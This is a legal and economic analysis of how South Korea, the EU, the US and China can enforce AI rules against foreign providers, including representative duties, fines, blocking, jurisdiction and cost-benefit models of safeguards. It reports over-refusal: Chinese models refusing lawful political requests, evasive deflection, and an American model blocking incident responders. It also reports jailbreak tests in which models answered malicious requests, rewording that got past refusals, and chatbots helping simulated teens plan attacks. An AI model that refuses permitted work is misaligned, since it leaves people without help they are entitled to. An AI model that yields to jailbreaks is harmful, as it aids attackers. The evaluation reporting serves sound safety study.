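States readily apply their laws to conduct abroad that has effects at home, but their power to enforce those laws normally stops at the border. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it. Korean officials therefore can't inspect OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, even if a Korean statute covers what the company does there. They have to work through something in Korea, such as a subsidiary, a bank account, an app store or an internet provider.

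### Domestic representatives in South Korea

Article 4 of Korea's AI Basic Act applies the act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* suggests this may reach further than the EU's rule, because an indirect effect could be enough even if the company never put its system on the Korean market. ChatGPT's answers to Kim So-young would meet either test.

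Article 36 is meant to give the government somebody in Korea to deal with. A foreign AI company with no address or place of business there must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds, which Shin & Kim list:

- The company's total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million).
- Its revenue from AI services in that year was at least 10 billion won (about $7 million).
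- It averaged more than a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of that year.

A smaller company must also appoint one if the ministry has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

The lawyer Lee Su-gyeong lists three tasks for the representative in *What Does a Domestic Representative Do?* (2026). The representative submits the results of safety measures for high-performance AI, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the safety measures for high-impact AI, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the law treats the company as having broken it.

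None of these tasks concerns a user's crime. In January the government's view was that no existing model was high-performance, and a general chatbot may not be high-impact either, so OpenAI's representative might have very little to submit. Article 36 also does not give a victim's family anyone in Korea to sue in place of OpenAI.

By 7 August 2026, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and reported the appointment to the ministry. Lee Na-yeon reported that Google had applied and was supplementing its application, while OpenAI had not completed the process. Some people in the industry thought foreign companies saw no urgency because they were already talking to the ministry, while others thought the companies were waiting for the law to change. A bill from May would require foreign companies to choose a Korean subsidiary as their representative if they have one, report any change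 of representative and keep a named person reachable at all times.

OpenAI has a Korean subsidiary, but a ministry official told Lee Na-yeon that Article 36 still requires a company to have a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service. OpenAI could contest that reading, since the provision covers companies without a place of business in Korea, but it has said that it will comply.

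Two other Korean laws also require foreign companies to appoint domestic representatives. In September 2025 the privacy regulator told 16 foreign companies, including OpenAI, to appoint their Korean subsidiaries instead of the separate entities they had chosen (The Asia Business Daily, *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives*). DigitalToday reporter Son found that OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy a day before the April 2026 deadline. The competition regulator now wants large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint representatives for consumer disputes by 21 January 2027 (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*). OpenAI could therefore have to answer to three Korean regulators through three appointments, none of which deals with violent crime.

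### A small fine and a long grace period

The highest fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won (about $21,000). Lee Su-gyeong notes that the enforcement decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won for failing to appoint a representative, whether it is the company's first breach or its third. Even the maximum fine is only 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the 1 trillion won revenue threshold. An official told Son that companies worried less about the penalty than about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law.

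The ministry's orders could hurt a company more than a fine. The ministry can inspect a company and demand documents, and the law firm Cooley reports that it can also suspend a service that threatens safety. But if a foreign company disobeys an order, the act provides only for another fine of up to 30 million won. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that under the high-impact rules, a company risks a fine only after it has disobeyed an order.

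The ministry is also limiting enforcement for at least a year from January 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that the ministry's September 2025 plan would postpone only fines during this period and still allow investigations and corrective orders. The final policy postpones most investigations as well. The duties already apply, and an official stressed to Son that the government has deferred only punishment.

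There is an exception for serious cases such as loss of life. The Gangbuk deaths could qualify because both men died after the act took effect. But the ministry would still need to suspect a breach, and the act does not require a general chatbot to refuse questions about dangerous doses.

### The suspension of DeepSeek downloads

Korea's privacy regulator got a much faster result from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It announced an investigation of DeepSeek's chatbot on 7 February, and new downloads of the app stopped in Korea on 15 February, after the company acknowledged neglecting parts of Korean privacy law. The regulator had found that the app was passing users' data to ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok.

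Accounts differ on whether the suspension was ordered. Digital Policy Alert records it as an order, while The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* describes it as voluntary and made at the regulator's request. A voluntary suspension would be stronger evidence of the regulator's influence, since a company that wants to stay in a market may comply without being ordered to.

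Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had accepted some of the regulator's recommendations and published a revised privacy policy in Korean, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. More than two months without new app users probably cost DeepSeek far more than 30 million won.

The measure was only partial. BusinessWorld reported that DeepSeek's web service stayed accessible in Korea throughout, so users could still ask it about medicines. The measure was also based on the handling of personal data, and a regulator that objected to what the chatbot told criminals would have needed a different law.

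### The EU's market rule

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Article 2). It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if people use the system's output in the EU.

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint, in writing, an authorised representative in the EU before offering its model there. Unlike Korea's rule, it has no revenue or user threshold, so it also applies to small startups. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and answer the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This duty conflicts with the representative's financial interest,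 because the provider pays it, and a provider could look for a representative who asks few questions.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and include examining a model's source code and ordering the provider to recall it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with 1 trillion won in revenue, 3% would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean maximum. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

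National courts in the EU must enforce the Commission's fines, and large American providers have subsidiaries there, as well as customers whose payments a court could seize. An American provider with no assets in the EU could refuse to pay, because American courts traditionally do not enforce other countries' penalties. For such a company, the threat of having its model taken off the EU market matters more than the fine.

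Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to a service for four weeks, which may be extended, if the service's breach persists, causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens life or safety. This is a last resort, and it could be used against a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot counts as an intermediary.

### Italy against DeepSeek and OpenAI

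Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, questioned DeepSeek in January 2025 about its use of personal data. Two Chinese companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the reply entirely unsatisfactory, ordered the companies to limit their processing of Italian users' data and opened an investigation (Garante, 2025). datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, explains that the Garante had a legal basis to act because Italians were using the web version, even though the app was missing from Italian app stores.

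The Garante had a good argument that its law applied, but it addressed its order to companies in Hangzhou and Beijing, where no Italian official could enforce it.

In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) acted against DeepSeek indirectly by notifying Apple and Google that the company's app was illegal content, because it unlawfully transferred users' data to China. Apple and Google then had to review the notice promptly and decide whether to block the app in Germany. Both have offices and large revenues in Europe, so a regulator can put pressure on them that it can't put on DeepSeek.

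Enforcement against OpenAI was easier, at least at first. In March 2023 the Garante ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, with clearer privacy notices and an age check. The Garante did not fine OpenAI until November 2024, when it imposed a €15 million penalty, partly because the company had failed to report a March 2023 data breach. It also ordered a public information campaign.

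The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court decided only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged breaches. Under the GDPR, a company whose main establishment is in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI had set one up in Ireland in February 2024, after the events but before the fine. The Garante unsuccessfully argued that the infringements were already complete by then, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

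*Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around a product's launch. A company could launch from abroad, break the rules, then open an office in one member state, which would end the power of the regulators already investigating it. The Irish regulator could still act in theory, but it would have to start again. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final one of its kind in Europe.

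The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission alone supervises their providers, and would still do so if a provider opened an office in Dublin.

### Blocking and filing in China

China relies much less on the foreign company's cooperation. Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, if a generative AI service from outside mainland China breaks Chinese rules, the Cyberspace Administration tells the relevant bodies to take "technical measures and other necessary measures". In practice, this means Chinese networks block the service, so enforcement does not depend on a local representative, a fine or a foreign court.

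China rarely needs to block foreign services, because most public chatbots are expected to complete a security assessment and filing before entering the market. A foreign company would also have to comply with China's foreign investment rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China or allow customers to use them there.

Foreign models still reach users through local companies and through software that gets around the blocking. The developers of the companion app Alien Chat connected it to a foreign model. The authorities prosecuted them but do not appear to have taken any action against the model's developer. The Measures also count such local companies as providers, so there is usually someone the authorities can act against.

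Blocking a foreign chatbot prevents all use of it, not just misuse. A patient in Shanghai who wants to ask ChatGPT about a prescription is blocked along with someone planning a poisoning, although both can ask a Chinese chatbot instead.

### Foreign companies and foreign victims in American courts

An American court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant, to hear a case. A company can always be sued in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. A court in another state has jurisdiction only if the company deliberately directed its business at that state and the claim relates to that business.

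OpenAI's headquarters are in San Francisco, so California's courts have jurisdiction over it. A Chinese developer with no American office could dispute the jurisdiction of any American court. *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025) would help a plaintiff against such a company. A Californian accused Shopify, a Canadian firm that processes online payments, of secretly taking his data. The Ninth Circuit let him sue in California, even though Shopify had not singled out the state as a market, because the company had allegedly accessed a device it knew to be there. A chatbot company that knowingly serves Californians does something similar, though a court might distinguish a conversation the user started from secret data collection.

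A plaintiff who wins against a Chinese developer may still collect nothing. Chinese courts have recognised some American judgments but have no general duty to do so.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI accepts that the California court has jurisdiction but argues that the court should decline to use it, under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) summarises its early September motion. OpenAI says that the victims, police, school officials and mental-health providers are in British Columbia, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena. It also says that the suits overlap with Canada's examination of its own institutions, and that this outweighs California's general interest in companies that "happen to be headquartered in the state".

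The argument about witnesses is strong on causation, because whether the police would have acted on a report depends mostly on evidence in Canada. It is weaker on breach, because OpenAI's staff decided not to report the shooter, and their testimony and emails are easier to obtain in California. The Supreme Court's decision in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) favours OpenAI because it gives less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. The judge had not ruled by early December.

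If OpenAI wins, the families of Kim's victims could expect the same objection if they sued in California, because nearly everyone involved in their case was in Seoul. They could instead sue in Korea, where the harm occurred, and ask a California court to enforce any judgment. California's statute on foreign money judgments lets courts enforce foreign damages awards under certain conditions, but it excludes fines and other penalties. The families might therefore be able to collect damages from OpenAI in California, even though the Korean ministry could not collect a fine there.

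### American restrictions on Chinese models

American restrictions on Chinese models mostly limit who may use them. For example, Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. The Commerce Department can go further and prohibit transactions in technology from countries it regards as adversaries, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

A 2024 US law put pressure on TikTok through app stores and hosting companies. Any that kept distributing the app after a deadline, while its Chinese parent still controlled it, risked a penalty of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Chinese AI models in general do not appear to face a comparable federal ban.

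These measures respond to concerns about espionage, foreign influence and national security. They would keep Chinese chatbots off officials' phones, but they impose no duty on the developers to prevent ordinary crime.

### Models that anyone can download

Most of the measures described so far act on a service, but a downloaded model can be used without one. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Small versions run on an ordinary computer, and a user can rent a larger machine for the full model. If Kim had put her questions to a downloaded model, there would have been no account to close or service to block, and perhaps no company in Korea to contact.

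The privacy regulators' approach would also have failed. If the model runs on the user's own machine, no data has to leave that machine, so the ground on which Berlin and Seoul acted does not apply. Even when Europeans use DeepSeek's own service, they send their data straight to a Chinese company, and an article from the privacy association IAPP raises the question of whether regulators were right to say that DeepSeek "transferred" that data to China.

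Korea's thresholds for requiring a domestic representative are based on revenue and users. A developer that gives its model away may have little revenue from AI services and no way of knowing how many Koreans run it, although a large company could still meet the test for total revenue. In the EU, Article 54 exempts free and open-source models from the representative requirement unless they pose systemic risk. If a model does pose systemic risk, the Commission could order the developer to withdraw it. The developer could take down the official files, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already made.

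Regulators can still act against the businesses between foreign developers and their users. Most people use models through an app or a cloud service, so a rule for those companies would reach most users. A regulator could also ask repositories such as Hugging Face, which China already blocks, to remove the model files. Under the Digital Services Act, illegal content includes information that breaks EU law through its connection with an activity such as selling a product. Berlin's notice applied that definition to an app, and a regulator could try to extend it to a model's parameters.

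These measures would miss the most determined users, whom it is most important to stop. Removing the files would also hurt researchers and small companies that use them lawfully. For open-weight models, a duty can be fully effective only if it applies before release, and only the developer's home state can reliably enforce it. South Korea can pass a law covering DeepSeek's next model, but whether DeepSeek tests the model before publishing it depends mainly on the company and the Chinese government.

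Criminal law is less affected. Someone who commits murder with the help of a downloaded model is as guilty as someone who used ChatGPT, and the computer that ran the model may hold a record of the questions. However, police could not ask a provider for chats that the user has deleted.

### American objections and trade pressure

Most leading general-purpose providers outside China are American, so rules on foreign developers are also the subject of a trade dispute. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum against what it called "overseas extortion" of American companies through foreign taxes, fines and regulations. In it, he told officials to consider tariffs in response and to examine whether EU and British rules encourage companies to undermine free speech. In August Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries with digital taxes or regulations that discriminate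 against American technology.

The American case is that the thresholds fall mainly on American firms, even if a law does not mention nationality, and that a fine based on worldwide turnover takes money a company earned outside Europe. American officials also argue that when one country makes a global service remove lawful speech, people elsewhere may lose it too. Some complaints are more about cost than fairness. ITIF, for example, says that Korea's act burdens companies with "process-heavy reporting".

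The Commission replies that its rules apply to every company that does business in the EU, and that its right to regulate is not negotiable. It has also enforced its digital rules against Chinese companies such as TikTok and AliExpress. A rule for the most capable models will mostly affect American companies as long as those companies make most of these models, so the uneven effect alone doesn't prove discrimination. Turnover-based fines also have a practical justification, because a fixed sum large enough to deter Google would bankrupt a startup.

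The local representative required by Article 36 puts foreign companies in roughly the same position as Naver, which the government can already reach in Korea. A fine of 20 million won is also so small that it is unlikely to be meant as protectionism. The United States has itself been willing to restrict foreign apps, including TikTok.

The EU and South Korea have both made written concessions to the United States. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November 2025, South Korea promised that its laws on digital services, including rules for online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. These promises do not specify which rules count as unjustified or discriminatory.

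In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act.

It is hard to tell how much difference the pressure has made. It did not stop the Commission from taking up its new powers over AI models in August 2026, or from designating ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act the same month. But no fine against a model provider has become public, and an official who wanted to withdraw an American model from the market would have to consider the possible effect on Europe's car exports. Korea has more reason to be careful because it depends heavily on exports to the United States. But the Korean government's wish to help its own AI companies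 adjust is enough to explain its grace period, which is therefore poor evidence that American pressure worked.

### Sanctions in the four systems

The table covers the main sanctions for breaching AI-specific rules. Damages and criminal penalties are additional. China's Interim Measures set no amounts and refer to other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

| System | Fines on providers | Measures against the service | Delay before full enforcement | Main weakness against a company with no local presence |
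|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 30 million won; 20 million won for failing to appoint a representative | Corrective orders, including suspension | At least a year from January 2026, except in cases such as loss of life | The ministry can hardly collect the fine, and it is small anyway |
| European Union | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for general-purpose models | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Until August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 | The Commission may find no assets to seize |
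| United States | Up to $1 million per violation in California; in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Court orders; bans on government use of some Chinese models | New York's law applies from January 2027 | Courts may lack jurisdiction or be unable to collect |
| China | Set by other statutes | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension; blocking of services from abroad | None | Blocking does not punish the company or remove downloaded copies |

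## What each regime gives providers reason to build

A provider that counts only its own costs adds a safeguard when the safeguard costs less than it saves in expected penalties and damages. Let C be the yearly cost of the safeguard and L the size of a penalty. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of paying that penalty without the safeguard, and p₁ the chance with it. The provider adds the safeguard if

C < (p₀ − p₁) × L

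If the safeguard reduces the risk of several penalties, the provider adds up the savings. C includes any revenue the provider loses because its model refuses more questions or answers them less well.

### A safeguard for $5 million a year

Suppose a chatbot company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could link a user's suspicious questions across separate conversations and have staff read the worst cases. This would cost $5 million a year and cut the yearly chance of each sanction discussed below from 6% to 1%.

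| Sanction | Amount | Expected saving per year | Fall in probability that would cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea's maximum fine under the AI Basic Act | About $21,000 | About $1,050 | None |
| California's maximum under SB 53, for one violation | $1 million | $50,000 | None |
| EU fine of 3% of turnover | $300 million | $15 million | 1.7 percentage points |
| One large damages award | $200 million | $10 million | 2.5 percentage points |

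The Korean fine would not justify the safeguard even if the company were otherwise certain to pay it. Either the European fine or the damages award would be enough to justify it. But 3% is the maximum that the European Commission can normally impose on a company this large. If the company expected a fine of 0.3%, the saving would be only $1.5 million.

The probabilities are invented, and they matter as much as the amounts. A safeguard reduces the risk of a fine only if omitting it might break the rule that the fine enforces. Korea's act does not require providers of general chatbots to connect suspicious conversations, and the Californian and European duties concern much larger harms than a poisoning. A safeguard against crimes like the Gangbuk killings would therefore hardly change the risk of any of the three fines. Most of the legal incentive would have to come from damages, which no court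 appears to have awarded against a general-purpose AI provider over a user's violent crime.

Negligence law can use a similar formula. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an article on crimes involving AI agents, mentions a disputed definition under which a company is careless if the probability of harm times the loss exceeds the burden of preventing it. That formula counts the victim's loss, but a self-interested provider considers only what it will have to pay.

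A safeguard's benefit can differ greatly from what it saves the company in damages. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at around $13 million. If the $5 million safeguard prevented one death every two years, its yearly benefit would be about $6.5 million, and leaving it out would be careless under the formula. But if families won $13 million in only one case out of ten, adding the safeguard would save the company just $650,000 a year in damages.

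### When other companies sell the product

The calculation is more complicated when a provider sells other businesses access to its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

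In this model, the cost of accidents falls as safety training data grows, but with diminishing returns. Accident costs are proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the effective amount of data and β measures how easily the AI model learns. If β is 0.5, halving the cost takes four times as much data, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original amount.

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the firms keep part of the benefit and it recovers only the rest through fees. Making the provider liable for accidents produces a similar result, since the parties can adjust the fees to account for the liability. Minimum safety standards increase investment in the model, but strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the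 market.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks. It also counts harm from accidents, such as a poisoning, only by what it costs firms in penalties or lost reputation. Even so, it supports putting some duties directly on providers, because they might otherwise leave too much of the work to their customers.

### Reputation, market access, insurance and insolvency

The simple calculation covers only penalties and damages, but a company may care more about its reputation, because customers can leave after a scandal even if no court finds it liable. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, invited companies to have their models tested and promised certificates and published results. A certificate could reward good safeguards by helping a company win customers, though only safeguards against the risks that the tests cover.

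Losing access to a market can cost far more than a fine. If a provider earned $500 million a year in South Korea, a two-month suspension would cost it about $83 million in revenue, roughly 4,000 times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. This may explain why a provider would change a product at a regulator's request even if the fine alone would not persuade it to.

Insolvency has the opposite effect. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that a company disregards liability beyond what it can pay. A startup with $20 million in assets would lose no more from a $200 million award than from a $20 million one. In the example above, the startup's expected saving from the safeguard would fall from $10 million to $1 million, so the startup would not pay for it. The paper adds that the cost of proving a case keeps many victims from suing,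 which weakens the incentive for rich companies too.

Compulsory insurance can help because it makes the company pay for the risk in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that risk-based premiums spread a future loss over many years, and that companies that could never pay a large award will not buy such cover voluntarily. It adds that large firms can also be unable to pay for the worst accidents. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer can tell good safeguards from bad ones. If every provider paid the same premium, each would have less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured.

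In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) reports that insurers are piloting cover for losses from chatbots' false answers. Such harms are relatively easy to insure because the victim and the loss are usually clear. A poisoning also has an identifiable victim, but insurers have little experience of how often chatbots contribute to one. Tran also notes that in cross-border cases it is uncertain which court would hear the claim and which country's law would apply. This makes a provider's liability harder to predict, and the provider may give claims from abroad little weight as a result.

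### Rules that reward not looking

If liability depends on what a company knows, monitoring can increase its legal risk. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and misjudge ten. A plaintiff can then show a jury ten documented mistakes, while a competitor that employed no reviewers would have only unread alerts. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a stronger case on foreseeability than most because OpenAI's staff reviewed flagged conversations.

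The usual way to counter a provider's incentive not to look for misuse is to protect voluntary checks. The EU's Digital Services Act protects good-faith searches, but whatever a host finds still counts as knowledge. A stronger protection would also cover honest misjudgements by trained reviewers, while leaving a company liable if it found a clear threat and ignored it. Negligence law also weakens the incentive, because a company can be liable for what it should have discovered.

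An overly broad protection would let a company review conversations carelessly without risk, while an overly broad duty to discover threats would require companies to read far more private chats.

### Rules that reward paperwork

A provider can satisfy a duty to publish a safety framework without improving its model, and it can weaken the framework later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how easily outsiders could notice such weakening. It collected the public safety frameworks of twelve frontier developers, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and compared each material change with the developer's published account of the revision.

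Sixty-four percent of material changes were silent under the strict standard, which required the account to identify both the commitment and the direction of the change. The share fell to 30% under a more lenient standard, which accepted a mention of the general type of commitment. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left 70% of weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of improvements.

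These figures describe documents, and a company may delete a promise but still do what it promised, or leave the promise in place and ignore it. The coding also involved many judgements. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and no other person coded the data independently. But repeated runs of the model largely agreed, and the basic difficulty for readers is clear enough.

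California already requires developers to give reasons for material changes. Zhu proposes also requiring a list of every change. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its main safety policy, though these show every edit without identifying the important ones. A list would make it harder for developers to withdraw promises unnoticed. Regulators also need to test the models, as the European Commission now can, to find out whether the safeguards work.

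The study also contains one of the clearest signs that a law has changed what a provider does. Anthropic's separate compliance framework promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update. Zhu found that this promise follows the California statute almost word for word, which is good evidence that the law influenced the document, but not that it influenced Claude's answers.

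### Rules that reward refusing too much

A ban that penalizes forbidden answers but not needless refusals can lead a provider to refuse harmless questions. Suppose each forbidden answer costs the provider $100,000 in expected penalties, and each refusal of a harmless question costs it one cent in lost goodwill. The provider would then refuse up to ten million harmless questions to avoid giving one forbidden answer.

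*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on lawful, nonviolent political requests, such as criticising a policy or organising a petition. The requests about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place were identical except for the names of the cities and the government. The four main Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about the foreign democracy. The four American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy.

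The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time. The excessive refusals therefore did not come from an inability to distinguish criticism from mobilisation.

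Chinese developers may make their models refuse too much because the law punishes forbidden answers more than unnecessary refusals. Liu and colleagues consider this possible, but training data or safety training on related subjects could produce the same pattern. Because their experiment only measures the models' behavior, it cannot show whether regulation caused it.

Regulators can counter over-refusal by measuring and penalising it, as China's safety standard does with its 5% limit. But a limit on outright refusals can be easy to meet, because a model can avoid a request without openly refusing it. The models did this in 23% of their political answers in Chinese, for example by sending the user to official channels. A test would have to count these answers too.

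Providers can also refuse too much when no law forbids the answer. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, its security team tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the safeguards blocked the work. Fortune (2026) reports that the team turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and complained that the American safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Giving verified professionals wider access would help in such cases, but it would do little for patients, who should not have to prove who they are to learn that two medicines are dangerous together.

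### One model or a different version for each country

If one country requires better safeguards than another, a provider can build them for everyone or only for the stricter country. EU law can protect people in Seoul only if providers build them for everyone. Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing arguments about this.

The first argument, by Christoph, is that companies can comply with AI rules country by country more easily than they could with data protection law. The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and keeping a weaker system for other markets then made little economic sense. With AI, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and give European customers and regulators more documents, which cost little to write compared with training the model.

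Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Companies that sign the Code would then apply its measures worldwide.

The arguments conflict less than they seem to. Christoph accepts that the most capable models may be an exception if the rules eventually require changes to the models themselves, and thinks the EU could influence them if it specified its requirements early enough. Much depends on the safeguard:

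| Safeguard | Where it operates | How easily a provider can vary it by country |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous training data | The model | With great difficulty, because it would have to train another model |
| Training the model to refuse | The model | With some difficulty, because it would have to train, test and update several versions |
| Output filters and conversation monitoring | The service | Fairly easily |
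| Age checks, account rules and reports to the police | The service | Easily |
| Risk assessments and public reports | Documents | Easily |

Training a model to refuse takes far less computation than its original training, so a large provider could afford several versions. Testing each version whenever the model changes would probably cost more than the refusal training. A provider may still prefer local versions if one government forbids answers that users elsewhere want.

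Liu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that restrictions can remain in a model when someone downloads it. Refusals were also more common for requests about China in their small sample of two open-weight models, although one of the two was American. Anyone who downloads a model gets the refusals that its developer trained into it, but not the filters that the developer runs on its own servers. Trained refusals are therefore one way a country's rules might affect foreign users whom its regulators never considered.

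The EU's worldwide influence is likely to be weak for the safeguards that matter most in a case like Gangbuk. A provider could run a system that links suspicious conversations in Europe and leave it switched off in Korea. The argument that EU rules discourage companies from offering weaker versions in other countries is therefore strongest for training data and refusal training, and weakest for monitoring and reporting.

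### What changed after orders and lawsuits

The easiest evidence to find is a safeguard that a company added after a regulator or plaintiff acted, but the timing alone rarely proves that the legal action caused the company to add it.

Italy's 2023 order against OpenAI comes closest. It very probably caused OpenAI to add an age check and clearer privacy notices, since these matched the regulator's concerns and came with ChatGPT's return to Italy. But neither change concerned crimes by users.

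In October 2025, Character Technologies announced that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations with its characters. A judge had let the Garcia suit proceed five months earlier, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. The suit, the law or bad publicity could have prompted the change.

The reasons for the changes that concern crime are similarly unclear. xAI restricted Grok's image editing while facing both regulators and public anger. OpenAI relaxed its criteria for referring users to the police within weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Seven families sued in California about two months after that change, so their suits cannot have caused it. But OpenAI may have feared such suits, wanted to satisfy the Canadian government, or concluded that its old policy was wrong.

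Such examples also give a biased picture, because companies announce improvements and journalists write about them, while a provider that receives a complaint and changes nothing attracts less attention.

### Refusal tests of Chinese and American models

Tests of what models refuse can show whether providers under different laws behave differently. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. Its testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

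Later tests had more mixed results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), the model refused most of 30 clearly malicious cyberattack requests, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

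The following month's update to a joint British and American assessment reported similar weaknesses in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive cyber operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of national law. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded files without additional filters, but tested the American models with their public safeguards. This is a fair test of what someone can do with a downloaded model, but weaker evidence of what a user of a developer's own chatbot in China would see. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* confirms that the earlier DeepSeek evaluation also used locally run models.

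*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also found a wide range. The models complied with 21% of harmful requests overall, from 8% for a small American Llama model to 38% for a Chinese Qwen model. Two models are too few to establish a national difference, especially when they differ in age and size.

For a closer comparison, Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. Chinese models refused more often than other models, and the gap was about 18 percentage points larger for the political requests, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.243). This difference disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. Rewording also got answers to about three quarters of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English, so a high refusal rate did not mean that a model was hard to misuse.

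Differences among American companies are at least as informative. In a test published in March 2026, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help, while Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. DeepSeek was the only Chinese chatbot tested, so American companies subject to much the same law behaved very differently.

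The campaign group concluded that most companies choose not to use available safeguards, according to its summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. The results partly support this, because two competitors' chatbots did refuse. Gizmodo cautions that the test seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. The test also did not measure how many harmless questions the two stricter chatbots would refuse.

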